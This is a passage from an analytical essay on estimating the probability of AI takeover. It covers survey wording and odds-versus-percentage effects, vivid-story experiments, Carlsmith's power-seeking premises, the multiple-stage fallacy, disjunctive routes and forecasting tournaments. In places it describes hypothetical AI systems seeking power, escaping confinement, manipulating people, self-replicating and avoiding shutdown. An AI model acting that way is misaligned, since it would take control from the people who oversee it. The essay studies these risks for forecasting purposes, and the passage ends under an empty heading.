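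The doubling of the median overstates the difference in opinion, because people prefer round numbers. Someone who thinks the risk is about 7% will probably write 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of the researchers who saw the "inability to control" version gave at least 10%. If about ten of those 661 people had written 5% instead, both medians would have been 5%. Judging by the means, which are a better guide, naming the cause raised the average estimate by about a fifth in 2023, far less than the threefold difference in the Poland forecast.

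The likely reasons are the same as for the Poland forecast. "Inability to control" suggests a cause of extinction, and some researchers may have judged only how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control. The time limit doesn't suggest a cause, and the researchers who saw it gave a slightly lower average, as they should, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Another question in the survey produced a larger inconsistency. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the 16.2% mean for extinction or disempowerment. Anyone who considers disempowerment extremely bad should have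 given extremely bad outcomes at least as high a probability as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming such powerful machines should have raised it further. The researchers may have given a lower figure because they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes, much as the doctors gave each illness a lower probability when their list was longer. The median was 5% for both questions, so the difference in means came from people with high estimates.

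The dates researchers gave for human-level AI varied even more with the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Before the second question, researchers had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. The questions also differed in their assumptions, since only the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

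The survey's figures are now three years old and predate most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024, but the results do not seem to have appeared. When a forum user asked about them in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also lists them as coming soon. The *FAQ* addresses a common suspicion that worried researchers were more willing to take part in the earlier survey. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

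### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and experts on various threats. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

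The institute then asked members of the same sample again, with two changes but no new information about AI. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It also asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000.

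Because participants saw the examples and the odds together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A commenter under the announcement proposed separating them by showing one group the rare events written as percentages and another group common events, such as a die landing on five, written as odds. If only the first group's estimates fell sharply, the rare examples would be responsible.

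The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described a partial test in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, and several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have been ranking AI extinction below the listed events rather than estimating its probability. Karger was unsure whether they had a poor sense of small numbers or were trying to convey that the risk is tiny.

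The way the question was asked may have distorted both estimates, so 1 in 30 million is not necessarily closer than 2% to what the public believes. People's estimates can shift towards the examples they are shown, even irrelevant ones. Percentages also distort answers, because most people rarely use any below 1%, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 2% because no smaller number comes naturally. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction but suggested about 15% when asked whether her figure was zero.

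Examples can help when the true figure is known. During the podcast, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, though. And unlike stings, extinction has no death rate to look up, so no one can check whether the examples brought the college graduates closer to the truth.

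The institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview, so it is unknown whether the effect would be as large among them. One of the institute's employees, commenting under the announcement, thought both groups would shift less than the public, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that with a factor this large, specialists could shift far less than the public and still give radically different estimates.

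AI Impacts gives some reasons to think that its respondents meant what they wrote. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant their figures literally but those who wrote 5% did not. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, although they had presumably compared AI with other rare dangers more often. These are good arguments that respondents who wrote 5% did not really believe the risk was one in a million, but the question format could still have distorted their answers to a smaller degree. Format does affect AI researchers' answers to other questions. Their combined forecast put an even chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away when they gave probabilities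 for fixed years, but 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities.

The choice of format can decide a policy question. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government could justify almost any precaution with the first figure and almost none with the second. In such cases, Karger advises running the calculation with several estimates to see whether the decision changes, which would mean that it depends on a number nobody can measure well.

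Comparing answers given in the same format is safer than relying on the numbers themselves. If one group answers 2% and another 4% to the same question in the same format, the second group probably does think the event more likely, even if neither number means much on its own. But comparisons across formats are almost useless. Comparing percentages from people who had read a takeover story with odds from people who had not would show nothing about the story's effect, because the format alone could produce a far larger difference than any story is likely to.

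Opinion polls often measure risk in words instead of numbers. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a later poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with a median of 2% unless people who choose "somewhat likely" mean something quite different by it. A person can call a one-in-fifty chance of extinction a moderate risk, because the word "risk" also covers how bad the outcome would be.

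After many of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, the institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, reports no correlation between the two, so track records have not yet helped to decide whose risk estimates to trust.

### Stories about victims

The best evidence that vivid writing about AI changes people's reactions comes from a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each danger, one story followed a single victim and another used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI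 risks before and after.

Concern rose after every story, but more after those with a single victim. Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and a mediation analysis attributed their extra effect to that vividness. This kind of analysis checks whether the stories that seemed more vivid also raised concern more. It can't rule out that something else, such as sympathy for the victim, made the stories both more vivid and more worrying. To test vividness separately, the researchers would have had to vary it while keeping the victim the same.

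Most of the stories came from news reports of harms that had already happened. The exception was an invented story about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system designed, and readers found it the most compelling. It is the closest the study came to a takeover scenario, but it does not describe a takeover, since a person who uses AI to make a poison remains in control of the AI.

The study supports the claim that a concrete victim makes AI risks feel more pressing. Its participants never gave a probability, so it does not show whether vivid detail makes people think a danger is more likely, or whether they follow the conjunction rule. A reader who learns how a deepfake ruined someone's life may well become more concerned without thinking deepfakes are more common, and that would not be a mistake.

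### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

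This study did measure probability. The average estimate of human extinction or severe disempowerment from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
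| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. It is unclear from the table whether this was because newcomers were hearing good arguments that the others had already taken into account, or because they were simply easier to sway. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

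The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people who take the danger seriously. A comparison group could have heard an equally able speaker argue that the risk is small, or a lecture on another subject, and then answered the same questions. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already around 50% on arrival.

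Respondents chose among seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%. In the middle of the scale, moving up one box counted as a rise of 20 points. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so their answers estimated the risk under that assumption rather than the overall risk.

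Soares presented a general case for danger. The event is evidence that people's estimates can change within an hour, but a test of takeover stories would have to compare estimates after hearing his case with and without the book's story of Sable.

### Random assignment to a scenario

Only one experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a vivid AI scenario or another text about the same danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in machine learning or had published in it, and gave each of them one of four passages. The first came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. The second was a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the third was an older warning about technology in general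 by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The comparison passage was an article from the magazine *Wired* that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including one that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. They became very slightly more concerned overall, but Field found no significant effect of any passage. Russell's passage got the highest plausibility ratings. One expert complained about the passage they had read: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

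This is weak evidence that stories fail to persuade experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and with groups that small only a large effect would have been detectable. The five-point agreement scale could also have missed small changes, since someone whose credence in catastrophe rose from 5% to 8% might well give the same answer as before. And the passages differed in their authors, arguments and subjects, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of vividness.

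A better model for such a test comes from research on other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one group of people write stories about their own futures with the help of an AI system that knew their circumstances. In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 Americans, the stories were about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. A second group in each experiment read a ready-made story on the same topic, and a third used the writing system for a story about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

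In both experiments, people who wrote about their own lives felt closer to the risk than people who read the ready-made story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The difference was more than twice as large when they were compared with people who did unrelated writing. The effect on support for government policies was less consistent. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than among people who read the story. Support for science funding was only 0.16 higher, and the difference from the unrelated writing group was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which could explain part of this inconsistency.

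The personal stories had larger effects on people who knew little about the topic, as they did at Harvard. But nobody in these experiments estimated how likely the events were. The result is a reason not to use one reaction as a measure of another. A takeover story could likewise make readers feel that the danger is near without changing how likely they think it is or their view of a pause.

### The missing experiment

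No published study seems to have kept a takeover claim fixed, varied the detail around it, and asked people to estimate the probabilities of both the story and the general claim. The experiment would not be hard to run. It would need a dated claim, such as AI takeover by 2050, and participants randomly assigned to five groups.

| Group | What people read | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only the claim itself | Gives the starting estimate |
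| Outline | One route to takeover, in a few plain sentences | Shows the effect of learning about a route |
| Full story | The same route with names, dates and scenes | Shows the effect of added detail |
| Opposite story | An equally detailed story in which humans keep control | Shows whether detail works in both directions |
| Unrelated story | A story of the same length about something else | Shows the effect of reading and then answering |

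Readers of the outline or the full story would estimate the chance that events happen as described and the chance of takeover by any route. Some should give only one of these estimates, because people asked for both may compare them and correct themselves. If readers of the full story rate it as more probable than readers of the outline rate the outline, the two groups' answers violate the conjunction rule, and the added detail has misled people.

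Readers' estimates of takeover by any route would show whether the story's detail also affects their view of the overall danger. Suppose readers of the outline give its route a 2% chance and takeover by any route 10%. If readers of the full story answer 4% and 10%, the detail has raised only their estimate for that route. If they answer 4% and 15%, it has raised both estimates, although names and scenes are not evidence that takeover is more likely. A difference between readers of the bare claim and readers of the outline would be harder to interpret, since the outline may have told people of a route they had overlooked.

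The extra detail in the full story would have to give readers no additional reason to expect takeover. If the full story explained why the AI system hides its aims and the outline did not, a higher estimate from readers of the full story might be justified. The researchers could ask a separate group to list every reason for expecting takeover that they find in each text, and could then revise the texts until the lists match.

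Everyone should answer in the same format, or half of each group should answer in percentages and half in odds. All participants should see the same examples or none. Each group would need about 900 people, or 4,500 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Far fewer might be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the Poland forecast. Asking participants again a few weeks later would show whether any change outlasts their memory of the plot. Separate questions about how bad a takeover would be and whether they support a pause would show which of these views had changed.

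## Splitting the takeover claim into stages or into alternative paths

Someone who distrusts takeover stories can calculate a probability instead. One method is to split the claim into stages that must all happen, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Another is to list alternative paths to takeover, any of which would be enough, and combine their probabilities. Both methods are mathematically sound, but multiplying stages often makes takeover look too unlikely, and combining paths often makes it look too likely.

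### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation with stages is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power, disempower humanity and so ruin its future. His argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or political strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people.

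Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, as the chain rule requires. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Their final median answers date from May 2023.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
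| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
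| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never been confident in the 5%. When he entered low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Readers can also update one premise and keep the rest, so someone who is now certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 can replace the 65% for that premise with 100%, which raises the product to 8%.

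The fifth premise already covers a complete AI takeover, and the sixth is only about how bad it would be. The probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The sixth premise is also largely a question of values, and a good record of predicting events gives a forecaster no special authority on whether a future run by AI systems would be worth less than one run by humans.

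Splitting the claim is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 21%, and the superforecasters' to 42%. For the last three premises, the products are 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were therefore more convinced than he was that people will build dangerous systems, but far less convinced that the danger will grow into a catastrophe. Telling them that AI is advancing quickly would address a premise they mostly accept.

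Carlsmith thought the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power was large. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments might respond to such damage with recalls, new laws or worldwide bans. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But he also thought that a world that had ignored enough warnings to reach that point would be in serious trouble, and he put the probability of the step at 40%.

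### Why the superforecasters' product and overall answer differ

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six together was 1%. Part of this gap may be arithmetical, because the median for each premise can come from a different person. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 80%, and a third gives both 20%. The medians are 20% and 20%, which multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. If the third forecaster had given both premises 80%, the medians would multiply to 64%, while the median product would still be 16%.

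The product of the stage estimates can therefore be higher or lower than the overall estimate, and in this survey it was each at different times. Good Judgment first collected answers in September 2022 from 21 superforecasters who worked alone. Their six medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall answer of 0.3%. The forecasters then debated the questions on a shared platform, others joined them, and by May 2023 the product was lower than the median overall answer.

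Most of the 21 forecasters gave an overall answer close to the product of their premise probabilities, but two gave much higher answers. One answered 15% when the product was 0.4%, and the other answered 5% when it was 0.007%. Both overall answers equal the forecaster's answer for the fifth premise, so these two may have repeated a conditional figure by mistake. They may also have been thinking of catastrophes that bypass some of the premises. A third forecaster wrote "20% or around 0%", which no single number can represent.

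The same superforecasters gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct or lost most of its potential because it lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) This is consistent with their 1% estimate, because the 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, to which they gave only a 40% chance, covers another 130 years, and doesn't require events to pass through the six premises. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives about a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200, and only some of that would fall before 2070. A worried writer who left out these conditions could quote 6% from the survey, and a sceptical one could quote 0.2%.

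Other skilled forecasters read the same argument and gave higher estimates. When members of the forecasting group Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had helped bring the conjunction rule into these debates, but in 2016 he warned that people were misusing it. In what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. This method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that then happen.

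His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave each a probability of about 50%, and arrived at an overall chance of 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%, and he won the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable. The more likely error was to assume that Trump would still have only even odds at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

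This error comes from failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Trump had a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who would pass each with 40%. In August, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, as Silver estimated. But his chance of passing all six is 11% rather than 2%, because a strong candidate tends to pass them all. If Trump passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the other two is 72%, close to the market odds.

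People can know the rule and still make the mistake. Yudkowsky thought that people update much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. A commenter on his post gave an example from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. One estimate put the chance that everything would go well up to and including long-term storage at about 3%. If it did, something must have changed. Cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, for instance. That would make almost every later obstacle easier to overcome too, and a forecaster with thirty stages to estimate would have to reconsider each one.

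Yudkowsky also blamed a neglect of alternative routes. If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, multiplying the stages' probabilities leaves out part of the outcome's probability. In Arbital's example, Trump skipped a stage because he won so many delegates that there was no fight at the party convention. Carlsmith acknowledged the same gap in his own argument, since someone might, for example, build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

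The remaining source of error is a reluctance to give high probabilities. The market price implied probabilities of about 80% and 90% for the last two stages. Yudkowsky thought these figures would have sounded overconfident from anyone who couldn't cite a market. Small differences of this kind compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, kept Carlsmith's 65% and 95% for the first and last premises but gave the four in between 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%, which raised the product from 5% to 30%.

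It is hard to tell whether the superforecasters made any of these mistakes. They gave a 25% chance to power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, and then only a 5% chance that it would go further. Perhaps they didn't fully imagine a world in which AI systems had already evaded developers and governments on that scale, or perhaps they did and concluded that a shock of that size would finally make people act. Both explanations fit the numbers, so only the forecasters' written reasons could help to tell them apart.

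### What would replace the multiplication

Yudkowsky recommended giving up the method altogether. Jeff Kaufman objected. He recounts in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that Yudkowsky had called his cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose, because he thought one route was by far the most likely. Friends had almost persuaded him that cryonics would work, but estimating each stage made him sceptical. He wanted to see more cases of the method being used, and how they had turned out, before anyone called it a fallacy.

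A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time". This is only one person's memory, but it is consistent with the general advice to break hard questions into parts. The method can correct the common tendency to overestimate the chance that one dramatic event will lead to another.

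Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises despite listing the dangers of doing so. He argued that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to be true. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. This is a strong reply for takeover stories, because nothing stops a story's details from inflating the estimate when a reader goes straight to an overall probability. Having to put a number on each step may lead the reader to notice one they don't believe.

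To check whether the number of premises had influenced his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to unintended power-seeking being much harder to avoid than to overlook, and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

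A person can estimate the probability of takeover both directly and in stages, then compare the results. If their direct estimate is 20% but the probabilities of the stages multiply to 1%, at least one of the two estimates needs to change. They might find that they set the probability of a stage too low or left out a route to takeover. If they find neither mistake, the 20% may have come from the vividness of a story.

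### Combining alternative paths

The criticism that takeover scenarios contain too many details led some writers to argue that the danger doesn't depend on any single detail. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes several ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. A new algorithm might suddenly make use of abundant existing computing power. AI systems might design ever faster hardware or more intelligent successors. Companies and governments might also hand over one task after another until AI systems ran most of society. Blocking one path would not be enough, because the others would remain open.

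A claim of this kind is disjunctive. If the paths are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one path does not occur, so their product is the chance that none does. With five independent paths that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The formula is only correct if the paths are independent, but paths to takeover probably share causes. The table shows how much dependence changes the result.

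| How five paths with a 10% chance each are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| There is a 20% chance of a careless world, where each has a 50% chance, and otherwise none can happen | 19% |
| They all happen or none does | 10% |

Adding more paths widens the difference. With twenty independent paths at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 88%. With the shared cause in the third row, the chance is 20% and can never be higher, however many paths an author lists, because none of them can happen unless the world is careless. When a shared cause makes paths tend to occur together, the formula for independent paths therefore gives too high a figure, whereas multiplying the stand-alone probabilities of stages that tend to succeed together gives too low a one.

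Slightly overestimating each path can also greatly inflate the total. Suppose that twenty independent paths each have a 1% chance, but a forecaster who rarely writes numbers that small gives each of them 5%. The correct total is 18%, and the forecaster's is 64%. This error is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and it is harder to catch because people who call a risk disjunctive seldom write down the probabilities. They list the paths, and readers get the impression that so many ways to fail must make failure likely. The research on unpacking found that naming possibilities can raise an estimate even when it adds no new facts.

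In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) agreed with critics about the burdensome details of the usual story and set out a table of alternatives. For example, an AI system need not be better than humans at everything if it is good enough at hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people. It need not escape either, because its owners might release it to make money, out of conviction, or because they trust it. Even an AI that stayed confined could be in control in practice. It might officially only advise a company, but if it had never been wrong, nobody there would risk their job by going against it.

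The table makes the usual story less essential, but each of Sotala's example scenarios still combines one option from each of several rows. The AI system has to acquire dangerous abilities, gain freedom of action, and turn against human interests. Suppose there are three independent routes to dangerous abilities and three to freedom of action, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one route works is then 49% for abilities and 49% for freedom. If the chance of hostile aims is 20% and the three requirements are independent of one another, the chance of meeting all three is about 5%. More routes to freedom would raise this figure, but never above the 20% chance of hostile aims.

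Some of the scenarios are disasters but not takeovers. In one that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems strike early because each fears that a rival will act first, and they do catastrophic damage before humans contain them. Sotala included such cases because he was also concerned with disasters that kill ten million people or more. But counting this scenario as a path to takeover would add the probability of a different event to the takeover estimate.

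### When safety needs many things to go right

If any one of several paths leads to takeover, humanity keeps control only if it avoids all of them, so a disjunctive argument for disaster is also a conjunctive argument about safety. Nate Soares, who puts the chance of ruin by misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, argues this way. When some people told him that he seemed to expect a long chain of unlikely events to end in disaster, he answered that survival was the outcome that depended on such a chain.

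He lists three things that have to go right. Circumstances must allow a plan to work, with enough time to carry it out and no government that wrecks it. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. And the company that builds the system must tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, without leaking its methods to less careful rivals.

Soares recognises that multiplying low probabilities for all these conditions would be the multiple-stage fallacy applied to survival. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, since a civilisation that can meet one is more likely to meet the others. So however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His pessimism therefore rests mainly on his judgment that humanity will handle AI about as badly as he thinks it handled COVID-19.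 A reader who expects governments and companies to become far more careful after a serious accident can accept the whole list and still reject his conclusion.

As a commenter objected, the list also relies on an unstated premise that an early AI system with the wrong aims would succeed in defeating humanity. This is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 5%. Soares's colleague at MIRI replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and cited the game of Go, where the best programs became unbeatable by humans about a year after first defeating a professional. The two sides disagree about how much success at a board game can tell us about success against armies and governments.

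Lifland made a more limited version of the argument. He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether one particular system would disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a position in which no company or government anywhere will deploy such a system. He wanted forecasters to think like players of a strategy game, in terms of positions from which they will probably win. If such positions are hard to reach, high probabilities for the later premises would be justified, even though they might feel overconfident.

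Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures in general would be too broad, because it would include the misuse of obedient AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems was important. Describing success and failure in equal detail, in line with Redelmeier and colleagues' advice, doesn't show which description is more accurate. Safety can also have alternative paths, such as a treaty, a technical solution, or AI systems that prove easier to control than expected. A list that requires all of them makes survival look too unlikely.

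### Conditional trees

Some forecasters use a method that is less rigid than a chain of stages and more explicit than a story. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction (a population of fewer than 5,000 people) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate, and said what their new estimate would be if each event occurred.

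When an event in a tree doesn't happen, the calculation continues on another branch with its own probability of extinction, whereas a chain of stages ends at the first false premise. The events in a tree can be warning signs as well as causes. A tree avoids two of the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy, because forecasters don't have to treat optional events as necessary or multiply a long series of cautious guesses. It doesn't make it easier for them to imagine how they would respond to something that hasn't happened, which they still have to do.

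McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how informative some of them were. A question scored well if its answer was uncertain and would considerably change the forecast of extinction, so a question about an event that almost certainly won't happen scored badly, however much the event would change the forecast. Nine of the 13 questions in the main comparison scored higher than all ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. On average, knowing the answer would remove only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

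Superforecasters most wanted to know about concrete harm, while experts also wanted to know whether developers had managed to align their systems with human aims. But nearly all the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were not, so the study can't show whether this difference came from the groups' training or their prior opinions.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagreed about

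In April and May 2023 the institute brought the two sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason their forecasts changed.

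Neither misunderstanding nor differing expectations for the next few years seems to explain the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair.

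They also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

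The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was about when the danger would come and what form it would take. This is hard to see from the figures for 2100 alone, which suggest that one group saw a serious danger and the other almost none.

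The worried participants also gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One commenter suggested that this difference might follow from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it will happen, while people who predict continuity can point to the record. Another noticed that the worried group began its summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the worried group's view. Soares makes the same argument, so the groups may have disagreed partly about which outcome needed the long explanation.

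### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

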